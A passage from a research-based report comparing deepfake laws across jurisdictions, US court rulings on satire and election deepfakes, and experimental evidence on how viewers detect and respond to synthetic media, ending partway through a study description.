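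The Commission also considers the people who will foreseeably see the content, rather than an "average" viewer. If they include children, elderly people or others who are easier to fool, it may be enough that the content would fool them. This makes the test stricter than it looks, because a joke that is obvious to regular readers of a satirical website may not be obvious to their grandparents. But the maker only has to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, so someone who posts a fake to subscribers isn't responsible for guessing that a stranger will copy it to the open web. That is fair to the satirist, but it leaves out reposting, which is one of the main ways fakes mislead people.

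If a deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. Viewers must be able to tell what sort of work it is from its style, setting or context, and ambiguous cases get the ordinary label. When a work both informs and entertains, the informative side prevails. The Commission's example of satire is an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their policy decisions.

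So a newspaper that publishes B, the photorealistic arrest, can't rely on having typed "satire" into the generator. A discreet credit may be enough if the handcuffs are made of red tape and the politician has just voted for more paperwork, but a picture of a plain arrest needs a clear label. E, the campaign parody in a cloned voice, also needs disclosure, and the campaign would have to show that voters could tell it was a parody before using a less obtrusive label. Machine-readable marks don't meet the disclosure requirement in either case, because people can't perceive them without a tool.

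The duty has two large gaps. First, it applies only to professional use, so a private hoaxer who posts B may not have to label it. Second, AI-written text needs disclosure only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and even then it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. F, the comic monologue for a senator, would usually need no label.

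Labelling illegal content doesn't make it legal. The Commission says that platforms must judge whether content is illegal without regard to any label, and people shown in a deep fake keep their rights over their data, image and voice.

### Rights over a face and a voice

Likeness laws usually treat the problem as one person using what belongs to another. The traditional American version, the right of publicity, mainly stopped companies from using a celebrity's face in adverts without paying. Generative AI has led lawmakers to extend it to voices and software.

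Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name, photograph and likeness. A simulated voice counts if people can readily identify whose it is. Someone is liable if they make a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person hasn't authorised it. The Act also covers those who distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce particular people's likenesses or voices without authorisation. Realism matters only indirectly, through whether people recognise the person. The Act exempts comment, criticism, satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them, which may protect a good human impressionist.

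NO FAKES, a bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. It is closer to a realism test, because it covers only a "highly realistic" digital replica that people can readily identify as a particular person. It exempts satire, parody, news and documentaries. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. The bill was still in committee at the start of 2026.

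For D, the video of a dead civil-rights leader telling jokes, the deciding factor is often how long ago the person died. California restricts realistic digital replicas of dead performers and other well-known people for 70 years after death unless their heirs agree. It makes exceptions for satire and parody. NO FAKES would also allow protection for up to 70 years. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed 50 years of protection, which would have ended in 2018 for a leader who died in 1968.

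The Danish proposal is otherwise the most ambitious of the group. It would amend copyright law so that everyone, famous or not, could object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or other physical characteristics without consent. The imitation would not have to be sexual or cause financial loss. The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. This approach is attractive because it starts from consent, covers only published, realistic material, and leaves room for ridicule. But judges would have to decide which satire is also dangerous misinformation, and people would disagree about B's case.

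Since October 2025, it has been a crime in Italy to cause a person "unjust harm" by sharing, without their consent, AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices that could deceive people about whether they are genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The offence isn't limited to sexual content. A fake video of a councillor promising to double council tax, which Meta would probably leave up with a label, could be a crime in Italy if it harmed the councillor. The provision has no exception for satire, though Italian courts recognise a right to satire and could apply it. A clear label would help a satirist because it makes the video less capable of deceiving anyone.

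### South Korea, China and India

South Korea has two very strict laws. One of them applies during the 90 days before a vote, when nobody may make or share AI-generated campaign audio, images or video that is hard to distinguish from reality, even with a label. Before then, campaigners may use such material if they label it. So a labelled version of E, the cloned-voice parody, would become illegal once the 90 days began. The ban is easy to enforce and gives false claims less opportunity to spread just before a vote, but it also prohibits a good deal of harmless mockery. American states have passed narrower election laws, some of which have already failed in court.

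South Korea changed its law on sexual deepfakes in 2024, after a scandal over Telegram channels where users swapped fake pictures of classmates and teachers. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the maker meant to distribute the material, and people who knowingly possess, buy, store or watch it can also go to prison. The law covers edits of someone's face, body or voice made against their will in a form that could cause sexual desire or shame. This standard is much broader than one limited to exposed intimate parts, and it doesn't explicitly require that the result look real.

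China goes furthest in protecting likeness. Its Civil Code defines a likeness as any image by which people can recognise someone, including drawings and sculptures. Using one without consent is generally unlawful, apart from listed exceptions such as news reporting. The Code also specifically forbids infringing likeness rights by defacing or vilifying someone's image or by forging it with technology. Satire isn't a listed exception, so A, the caricature of a head of government as a baby, could infringe the politician's rights even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A consent test can restrict political cartoons in this way when no realism test limits it, which is why people who value such cartoons want that limit.

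Since 2023, Chinese companies that offer face or voice editing have had to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their separate consent. The company only has to issue the prompt, so a dishonest user can ignore it. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require visible or audible labels on AI content that could confuse people, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check for these labels.

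India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, apply mainly to platforms and AI services. They cover synthetic audio and video that appears real and shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. Services must label this material and attach metadata, and large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic. AI services must also try to prevent some kinds of output, including non-consensual intimate images and deceptive depictions of real people. The rules do not explicitly exempt satire. The government also cut platforms' deadline for obeying official removal orders from 36 hours to three, so platforms are unlikely to consider carefully whether a post is a joke.

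### The elements side by side

The table gives the main rule in each law. "No" means that the element isn't part of the test.

| Law | Conduct | Realism | Intent | Distribution | Consent | Satire exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN, crime against adults | Publishing a sexual forgery | Indistinguishable as a whole | Harm intended or caused | Required | Prevents the offence | None, but public concern counts |
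| US TAKE IT DOWN, removal | Leaving an intimate image up | Not stated | No | Required | Complainant says it is missing | None |
| England and Wales, 2026 | Making or requesting a sexual fake | Appears to be or include a photo or film | Making must be deliberate | No | Reasonable belief is enough | None |
| EU nudification ban | Supplying or using a tool | Credible face, voice or body | User's purpose; supplier's purpose or poor safeguards | No | Must be explicit | None |
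| EU deep fake label | Professional use without disclosure | Could pass as authentic in context | No | Expected audience counts | No | Lighter label if evident |
| Italy, 2025 | Sharing a harmful fake | Could deceive | No special purpose | Required | Prevents the offence | None in the article |
| Denmark, draft | Publishing an imitation | Realistic | No | Required | Prevents the claim | Yes, with limits |
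| South Korea, sexual | Making, sharing, possessing or watching | Not stated | Knowledge, for possession and viewing | No | Against the person's will | None |
| South Korea, election | Campaigning with deepfakes | Hard to distinguish | Campaign purpose | No | No | None |
| China, Civil Code | Making, using or publishing a likeness | No | No | No | Usually required | None listed |
| India, 2026 | Offering or hosting unlabelled fakes | Appears real | No | Mostly | Matters for intimate images | None |
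| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Public use of a voice or likeness | Person is identifiable | Knows it is unauthorised | Required | Prevents the claim | Yes |
| US DEFIANCE bill | Sharing a sexual forgery, or making one to share | Indistinguishable, even if labelled | Knows of or ignores the lack of consent | Shared or meant to be | Prevents the claim | None |
| US NO FAKES bill | Public use of a digital replica | Highly realistic | Knowledge matters | Required | Prevents the claim | Yes |

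Satire exceptions appear almost entirely in laws about likeness and labelling. Lawmakers apparently see little satirical value in sexual deepfakes, or don't trust courts to tell which ones are satire. Requiring a bad motive is the rarest approach. Even laws that mention intent usually accept an alternative, such as actual harm, or require only that the person knew what they were doing.

### Request C under four of the laws

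Assume first that the classmate in C, the private bikini edit, is an adult and hasn't agreed.

In the United States, the user commits no offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Nobody has published the picture, and a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini isn't an "intimate visual depiction", which requires exposed intimate parts or sexual activity. If the user posted it to the class chat, it still wouldn't meet that definition, so the person pictured couldn't rely on the 48-hour removal duty either.

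In England and Wales, the question is whether the bikini picture shows her in an "intimate state", and keeping the picture private makes no difference. The law counts breasts or buttocks covered only by underwear as an intimate state, but swimwear isn't obviously underwear, and people wear it in public. A picture of her in an opaque bikini on a beach probably falls outside the offence, though a transparent bikini or a sexual pose could bring it within.

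**European Union.** The nudification ban doesn't cover realistic pictures in which intimate parts stay hidden, so a service that offers only bikini edits isn't a banned nudification tool. The ban may apply to the service if the bikini is so small or transparent that it reveals intimate parts. A user acting privately probably isn't covered in either case.

The user faces the most legal risk in South Korea. The edit is against the woman's will, a court could well find that a bikini picture made from a holiday photo may cause sexual shame, and the promise to keep it private is no defence. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that the picture was sexual enough.

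American, English and EU law all have separate rules on sexual images of children. If she is fifteen, making the picture "just for me" gives the user no protection under those rules. But a bikini picture isn't automatically a sexual image. Much depends on the pose, the focus and how the user asks for it.

If the request says "naked" instead of "bikini" and the woman pictured is still an adult, the user commits a crime in England and South Korea as soon as the picture exists. In the EU, a company breaks the nudification ban if its service reliably produces such pictures on request and has no reasonable safeguards. In the United States, the user doesn't break the TAKE IT DOWN Act until they post the picture or threaten to.

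## How courts have treated satire and parody

American satirists don't need a statutory exemption because the First Amendment limits both what the government can punish and what private people can sue over. The Supreme Court set out the main rule for satire in 1988, in a case about a fake advert.

### Hustler v. Falwell

In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a parody of adverts for Campari, an Italian liqueur. In the real adverts, celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. In the parody, Jerry Falwell, a television preacher and leader of the conservative group Moral Majority, described a drunken first time with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine included small print at the foot of the page telling readers not to take it seriously.

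Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the advert as fact. But it awarded him $200,000 for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct but not a falsehood. Larry Flynt, the publisher, had testified that he wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity, which left little doubt that he intended to hurt him.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. The Court reasoned that political cartoonists often mean to wound, and that jurors can only tell an outrageous cartoon from a harsh one by their own tastes. A public figure therefore can't win damages for this kind of distress unless the publication contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for whether it was true. Lawyers call that state of mind "actual malice". The name is misleading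 because the test doesn't depend on spite, so Flynt's spite did not make him liable.

The rule combines a realism test, based on whether a reasonable reader would take the depiction as fact, with a test of what the publisher knew. A wish to humiliate isn't enough to make the publisher liable. Under this rule, the ink caricature in A is about as safe from an American lawsuit as speech can be. Private people get more protection because they can usually win a defamation case by proving carelessness, but they too must show that someone would take the depiction as fact.

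### Fakes that don't exaggerate

Readers could tell that the Falwell advert was a joke without reading the small print. Nothing in the photorealistic image of an arrest in B shows that it is a joke. A picture of a politician in handcuffs implies that the arrest happened, and a court could treat that implication as a false statement of fact.

The actual malice standard also fits fabricated material badly. The Supreme Court created it in 1964 to protect newspapers that make honest mistakes about officials. Someone who fakes a video always knows that the events in it didn't happen, so a literal reading of the standard would give satirists no protection.

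In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court considered a Dallas newspaper's invented story about a judge jailing a six-year-old over a book report. Some readers believed it. The court asked whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly ignored, that reasonable readers would take the story as fact. It also held that a few fooled readers don't decide the question, because some people will mistake any satire for fact.

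This is a sensible fix, but the Texas story contained absurdities that a careful reader could spot. The experiments with recent generators suggest that careful viewers often can't spot any sign that a good deepfake is fake. Courts then have to rely on the content, the caption and the setting, and a repost can remove the last two.

Text has a similar problem. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court observed that readers usually take quotation marks to mean that the speaker used those words, but not in obvious fiction. The senator's monologue in F is therefore fairly safe in a humour column. The same monologue could support a defamation claim if it included a damaging admission and appeared in something that looks like a news report.

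### Comedy III and the sale of a likeness

A celebrity can also sue because somebody is making money from their face, even if nobody is deceived. The artist Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and Comedy III, the company that owned the dead comedians' rights, sued him. In 2001 the California Supreme Court asked whether Saderup had transformed the likeness into something more than an imitation. The test is whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of the work. In close cases, a court can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame.

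Saderup lost because his drawing was skilful but literal. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's portraits of celebrities might be transformative enough to be protected, and it listed "heavy-handed lampooning" as one way to transform a likeness. Two years later it allowed a comic whose half-worm villains resembled the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. In 2013, federal appeals courts ruled against a video-game company whose football game showed realistic college athletes playing football, as they did in real life.

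The test favours distortion, so it often gives the same answer as a realism test, but it doesn't depend on deception. Saderup lost even though his drawing deceived nobody. In D, a service that sold realistic videos of the dead civil-rights leader would be in a weak position if customers were mainly paying for the face and voice.

### California and the Harris parody

Neither doctrine settles what a state may ban before an election. The Washington Times (2026), citing the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that more than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes. The best-known challenges to these laws arose from one video.

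In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advert narrated in an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The voice calls itself "the ultimate diversity hire", according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed two bills on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued within minutes.

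The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute election content. It covered digitally created or altered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Any recipient could sue, even over a repost. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer, and the required lettering was so large that it would often have filled the screen.

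Judge John Mendez blocked the law in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) reasons roughly as follows:

1. The law singled out speech about elections, and it punished fakes that hurt a candidate while ignoring fakes that helped one. It therefore had to survive strict scrutiny, which means that the state must have a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive way of serving it.
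2. California did have a compelling interest. Deepfakes can mislead voters, as when robocalls in Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote.
3. The state had less restrictive options. It could have banned only false claims about when and where to vote, limited lawsuits to candidates who were actually harmed, or relied on defamation law and fact-checking. It hadn't shown that these would fail.
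4. The law was too vague, because whether a fake helps or harms a candidate depends on who is watching.

California's lawyer made the vagueness problem worse at the hearing by declining to say whether the Harris video broke the law, even though Newsom had already called it illegal. An ordinary satirist had little hope of telling what the law allowed if the state couldn't classify the most famous example.

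The injunction protects only Kohls and the other plaintiffs, who include the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Other satirists can cite the ruling, but it doesn't bind every court that might hear a case against them.

California's second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Mendez struck it down under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that generally stops states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. Mendez found that Section 230 overrode the whole law and so didn't rule on free speech. The ruling covers only X and the video platform Rumble, Courthouse News reported, though California separately agreed not to enforce the law against Kohls and the other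 satirists.

California appealed, and the appeal still seems to be pending. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, says outside groups have filed eleven briefs supporting the challengers. If the appeals court decides that Section 230 doesn't override AB 2655, judges will have to consider the free-speech arguments that Mendez avoided.

### Minnesota's unresolved law

Minnesota's 2023 law combines tests of realism, intent and distribution. It applies to anyone who shares a deepfake in the run-up to an election, without the consent of the person shown, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person sharing it must know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and it must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. According to FindLaw, a court can jail a first offender for up to 90 days and fine them up to $1,000. A state or local candidate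 who breaks the law also forfeits their nomination or office.

Most of these conditions don't help satirists, who know that their videos are fake, rarely have consent, and often hope to change votes. Their protection therefore depends almost entirely on the realism test.

Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Kohls had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled him to sue, because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the statute. Franson did have standing, since her unlabelled repost was arguably illegal. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, so the court refused to suspend it, without deciding whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota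 Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

In a petition for rehearing, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that the statute's only test is how realistic the video is. The court denied the petition. Its reading helps satirists who label their work, but it means the same file can be legal on Kohls's page and a crime on Franson's. Mendez, applying similar "reasonable person" wording, had concluded that Kohls's video could fall within California's law despite its title.

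According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), an expert defending Minnesota's law cited a nonexistent journal article that ChatGPT had generated. The judge excluded the expert's declaration, which had argued that free speech alone can't counteract deepfakes.

X brought its own suit in 2025, relying on the Constitution and Section 230. That December, the judge found that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim and left the free-speech claim on hold. X has since amended its complaint, and Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The Kohls case is waiting for possible coordination with X's. More than three years after Minnesota passed the law, it remains enforceable, and no court has ruled whether it violates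 the First Amendment.

### The Babylon Bee in Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The law applied from February of each election year until the general election, and only to media that could convince a reasonable viewer. It had no exception for satire, but it exempted content with a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

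The Babylon Bee sued with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for them on 30 January 2026, three days before the law was due to take effect for that year's election.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) follows much of Mendez's reasoning. Judge Park found that Hawaii had a compelling interest in honest elections but hadn't shown that education, fact-checking and existing laws would be inadequate. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people recognise deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The state's lawyers also conceded that the law covered a private message seen by only one person. Park also found the law overbroad and vague, and permanently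 barred the state from enforcing it. This seems to be the latest ruling on Act 191.

Hawaii had argued that satire, by definition, can't deceive a reasonable viewer. Park disagreed, noting that people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news. That point helped the satirist win, but it also supports the state's reason for wanting labels.

These rulings threaten some deepfake laws more than others. Political speech gets the strongest protection, and a guest on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota would find it much easier to defend its separate law on AI-generated intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also covers such images, has the same advantage.

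### Whether a label spoils the joke

Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", and Park quoted the line. Parody often depends on the audience half-believing the imitation for a moment, and a notice across the screen prevents that. Another objection, this one of principle, is that a satirist who has to print the government's words on their work no longer fully controls what it says.

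Newsom's office took the opposite view. A few weeks earlier, after Mendez's ruling on AB 2655, it had said that it still considered "commonsense labeling requirements" important for elections, according to The Washington Stand. The history of the Harris video supports that view. Kohls labelled the video voluntarily, and people still found it funny. But the label was in the title, so it disappeared when Musk shared the video. A label in the picture itself would have been more likely to stay with it.

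The claim that labels ruin jokes is convincing for the enormous notices that California and Hawaii required, but much weaker for a small permanent mark. California asked Mendez to strike only the size requirement and keep the rest of its disclaimer rule. He refused, partly because the remaining rule would have applied to satire and not to more harmful fakes. No court in these cases ruled on a requirement to put a small mark on all realistic election deepfakes. Such a requirement would still face strict scrutiny in the federal courts that cover California and Hawaii, which apply it even to plain factual disclosures if the speech isn't commercial. The EU, by contrast, requires at least a discreet disclosure even for evident satire. Experiments are needed to determine whether viewers believe a fake less when it carries a label, and the judges mostly had competing experts.

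### A stretched face in Germany

German courts start from the rights of the person shown. In 2000 the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* published a photomontage of Ron Sommer, then head of Deutsche Telekom, sitting on a crumbling T, the company's logo. Sommer objected that the magazine had stretched his head by about 5%, which made his face look longer and heavier, but he didn't object to the joke itself.

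Germany's Federal Constitutional Court sided with Sommer in 2005 and sent the case back to the court that had rejected his claim. Readers could tell that he hadn't really sat on a giant T, but not that the magazine had altered his face. The court reasoned that photographs show people what someone looks like, and that the right of personality protects against manipulated pictures that appear authentic. This protection applied even if the editor meant well or the change was flattering.

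The German approach applies a realism test to each part of an image separately, so an obvious joke doesn't excuse a hidden falsehood inside it. That would be a problem for B if the satirical point were clear but the handcuffs looked real. An American court would almost certainly have dismissed the complaint, since a slightly longer face is hardly defamatory.

European judges tolerate a lot of obvious distortion. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled four to three that Austria had been wrong to ban the exhibition of a painting showing public figures in sexual positions. The artist, Otto Mühl, had used newspaper photographs for the heads and painted the naked bodies. The majority treated the painting as caricature because nobody could take it for a record of real events.

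### Request E in an American court

If a rival campaign posts the cloned-voice parody in E and the candidate sues for defamation, the candidate must show that a reasonable listener would take the clip as real and that it is false and damaging. The candidate must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the campaign knew listeners would believe the clip or recklessly ignored that risk.

If the voice boasts about having no policies and hating voters, the candidate loses straight away. If it calmly promises to close the local hospital, the words don't show that it is a joke, so much depends on the small label. The label probably protects the campaign if ordinary viewers would notice it, but showing it in pale grey for half a second might even be evidence that the campaign expected people to miss it.

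But the candidate could lose a defamation suit even if thousands of voters believed the clip, because defamation law protects reputations and closing a hospital is unpopular rather than disgraceful. California and Hawaii tried to fill this gap with laws about "electoral prospects", but judges found that phrase too vague or too speculative to justify punishing speech.

A claim based on *Comedy III* would probably fail too, because the campaign isn't selling the candidate's voice and the test favours uses such as mockery. The Minnesota ruling suggests that the label would keep E outside that state's law. Elsewhere the answer varies because, as Shapanka points out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

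The person who reposts E without mentioning the label may be harder to sue than the campaign. Section 230 protects users as well as platforms, and the California Supreme Court held in 2006 that it covers individuals who repost someone else's defamatory statement. Someone who edits the label out of the clip has a weaker defence because they have arguably created something new.

### What a company may still refuse

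None of these rulings requires OpenAI or Anthropic to make a parody. The First Amendment restrains governments, so users have no constitutional claim against a developer whose model declines their request. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own expression. A developer could make a similar argument against a law that forced its model to produce satire, though the Court wasn't considering generative AI.

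Suing for breach of contract is difficult too. In *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber*, Goldman describes a paying X user who lost a case about suppressed posts, but notes that some appeals rulings point the other way. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, another court held that Section 230 protected X when it suspended an account that an AI system had allegedly selected. Both cases concern content users wrote, and a refusal to generate something new may raise different issues.

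Section 230 protects platforms from liability for information that somebody else provides, but it may not protect a developer whose own model produces a defamatory video. A developer could therefore reasonably refuse some requests that a satirist could lawfully carry out alone.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government officials can't coerce private businesses into suppressing speech on their behalf. A governor therefore can't threaten an AI developer into rejecting every joke about the governor, though the developer can choose to reject them.

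## Experiments and surveys: what viewers and victims respond to

The judges in the election cases relied mostly on competing experts to assess how voters react to fakes and labels. Psychologists have tested some of those reactions directly. A warning weakens a deepfake's influence but usually doesn't remove it, and a video can lower viewers' opinion of a politician even when they doubt it. In surveys, people object to sexual deepfakes even when a label says they are fake, and the maker's motive affects how people judge making a fake more than how they judge sharing it.

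### Spotting fake faces, voices and videos

People's accuracy at telling generated pictures from real ones ranges from worse than guessing to about 85% across studies, probably in large part because researchers prepare the pictures differently. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants distinguished real portraits from generated ones only slightly better than chance, and they needed more than ten seconds on average to do clearly better than guessing. Few people look at a picture in a feed for that long. The researchers recruited mainly through personal networks and social media, which probably attracted people who know AI well, so the wider public might do worse.

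When people misjudge whether something is AI-generated, they often mistake fakes for the real thing. Tan and colleagues cite a large cross-country study from 2024 in which participants often scored at or below chance on images, audio and text, and tended to think humans had made the AI material. Kim and Kim describe research on "AI hyperrealism", in which viewers judged some generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than real faces. Cloned voices had not reached that point, according to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025).

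Studies differ on how well listeners can spot synthetic voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people did better than chance with both voices and faces. But in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 recordings of scam calls and did worse than chance, although about 41% of them had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes. With so few clips, a few misleading ones can lower the overall score. The listeners also relied on emotion and tone of voice, which generators increasingly imitate.

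Ivory and colleagues also found that skill at spotting fake faces didn't carry over to fake voices. This complicates laws that depend on whether a "reasonable person" would believe a fake, because the same person may catch a generated face and miss a cloned voice.

Whether viewers spot a fake video depends heavily on what the person in it appears to do. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes two experiments that the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In one, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes from a feed of eight news videos. 21% caught a fake Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% caught a fake Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

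So viewers use what they know about the world as well as what they see. Many would doubt B, the photorealistic picture of a head of government being arrested, because they would expect to have heard about it. They would have less reason to doubt a fake of a local councillor promising to raise council tax. A realism test based only on how a picture looks would treat the two alike.

Participants also rejected real footage. Half of the Republicans believed a genuine clip of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, compared with 20% of the Democrats. A liar could exploit such doubt, but deepfakes may not be the cause, since partisans have always had reasons to dismiss unwelcome news.

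### Whether video persuades more than text

In their other experiment, Barari and colleagues put an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary, into a mock Facebook feed. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video lowered opinions of Warren only slightly more than the audio or text did, and no more than an ordinary attack advert did.

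*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its 443 participants saw fabricated political scandals as homemade deepfakes, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes created false memories and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than text.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. The videos did similar damage whether their makers had used AI or ordinary editing.

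The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Barari and colleagues mainly compared how many people believed the scandal, whereas Dan measured attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. But Barari and colleagues measured attitudes too, so the difference in outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Warren was also nationally famous and had recently run for president, so many participants had probably made up their minds about her, and one more item in a feed could do little to change them. The deepfakes of 2020 were also easier to recognise than today's, so the result is weak evidence about current video.

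The disagreement matters for F, the senator's invented monologue. If text deceives as many people as video, rules that cover only faces and voices miss a comparable risk, and Anthropic's stricter rule on writing about public figures is easier to justify. If Dan is right, it is reasonable to worry less about F than about B. Dan's comparison of AI with ordinary editing also supports the Oversight Board's view in the Biden case that a fake's harm doesn't depend on the software used to make it.

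None of these experiments compares a cartoon with a photorealistic picture of the same politician, which would be the most direct test of a realism rule. The closest is *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025), in which 212 Americans saw 40 pictures with headlines. Half were Midjourney images with false headlines about subjects such as animals and accidents, and half were real photographs with true headlines. Participants rated how realistic each picture was, then how much it supported the headline, and later rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10.

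Belief in a false headline rose by about 0.36 points for each extra point of realism, and by 0.29 for each extra point of evidence, meaning how strongly the picture seemed to support the headline. Both are correlations, because the researchers used the participants' own ratings and didn't make matched versions of each picture. Someone who finds a story plausible may also find its picture more realistic. Every image imitated a photograph, so the experiment compared better fakes with worse ones and didn't test caricature.

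The evidence rating is still useful for content rules. A blurry picture of a minister taking an envelope of cash seems to prove a good deal more than a perfectly realistic portrait of the minister, so a developer could reasonably be stricter about the blurry picture.

### Damage from videos that viewers doubt

A politician can lose support over a video that most viewers don't find credible. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American video, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but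 still thought less of both politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among people who had supported them.

*Beyond Credibility* reports a similar result from 802 participants. They rated a deepfake of a politician as having low credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician.

These results fit Story and Jenkins's argument that a fake can damage someone's social identity without fooling anyone, but they don't quite prove it. Even when the average believability score is low, a minority may have believed the video completely, and that minority could account for much of the drop. To rule this out, researchers have to look separately at people who were sure the video was fake.

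Experiments on fact-checks gave conflicting results. In Dan's experiment, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but did not improve the politicians' reputations. One likely reason is that Hameleers and colleagues chose wildly uncharacteristic speeches, which many viewers already doubted, so a correction had little false belief to remove. Dan's scandals may have been easier to believe, leaving more for the fact-check to correct.

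The damage in the Hameleers experiment had mostly faded by the end of the week, which is reassuring about a single clip seen early in a campaign but less so about one released the night before a vote. A real campaign can also repeat a fake many times, add commentary and keep the subject in the news. The American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, though they didn't find it any more believable.

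Most political deepfakes may not resemble the ones in these experiments. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive. Experiments with fabricated scandals can therefore show how much harm a deceptive fake might do, but they are poor evidence about the jokes that a broad ban would also remove.

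### Warnings before a video

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people ignore a video once they know it is fake. They filmed an actor playing John Carter, an invented local official, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe, and made a deepfake version by swapping in another actor's face. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession.

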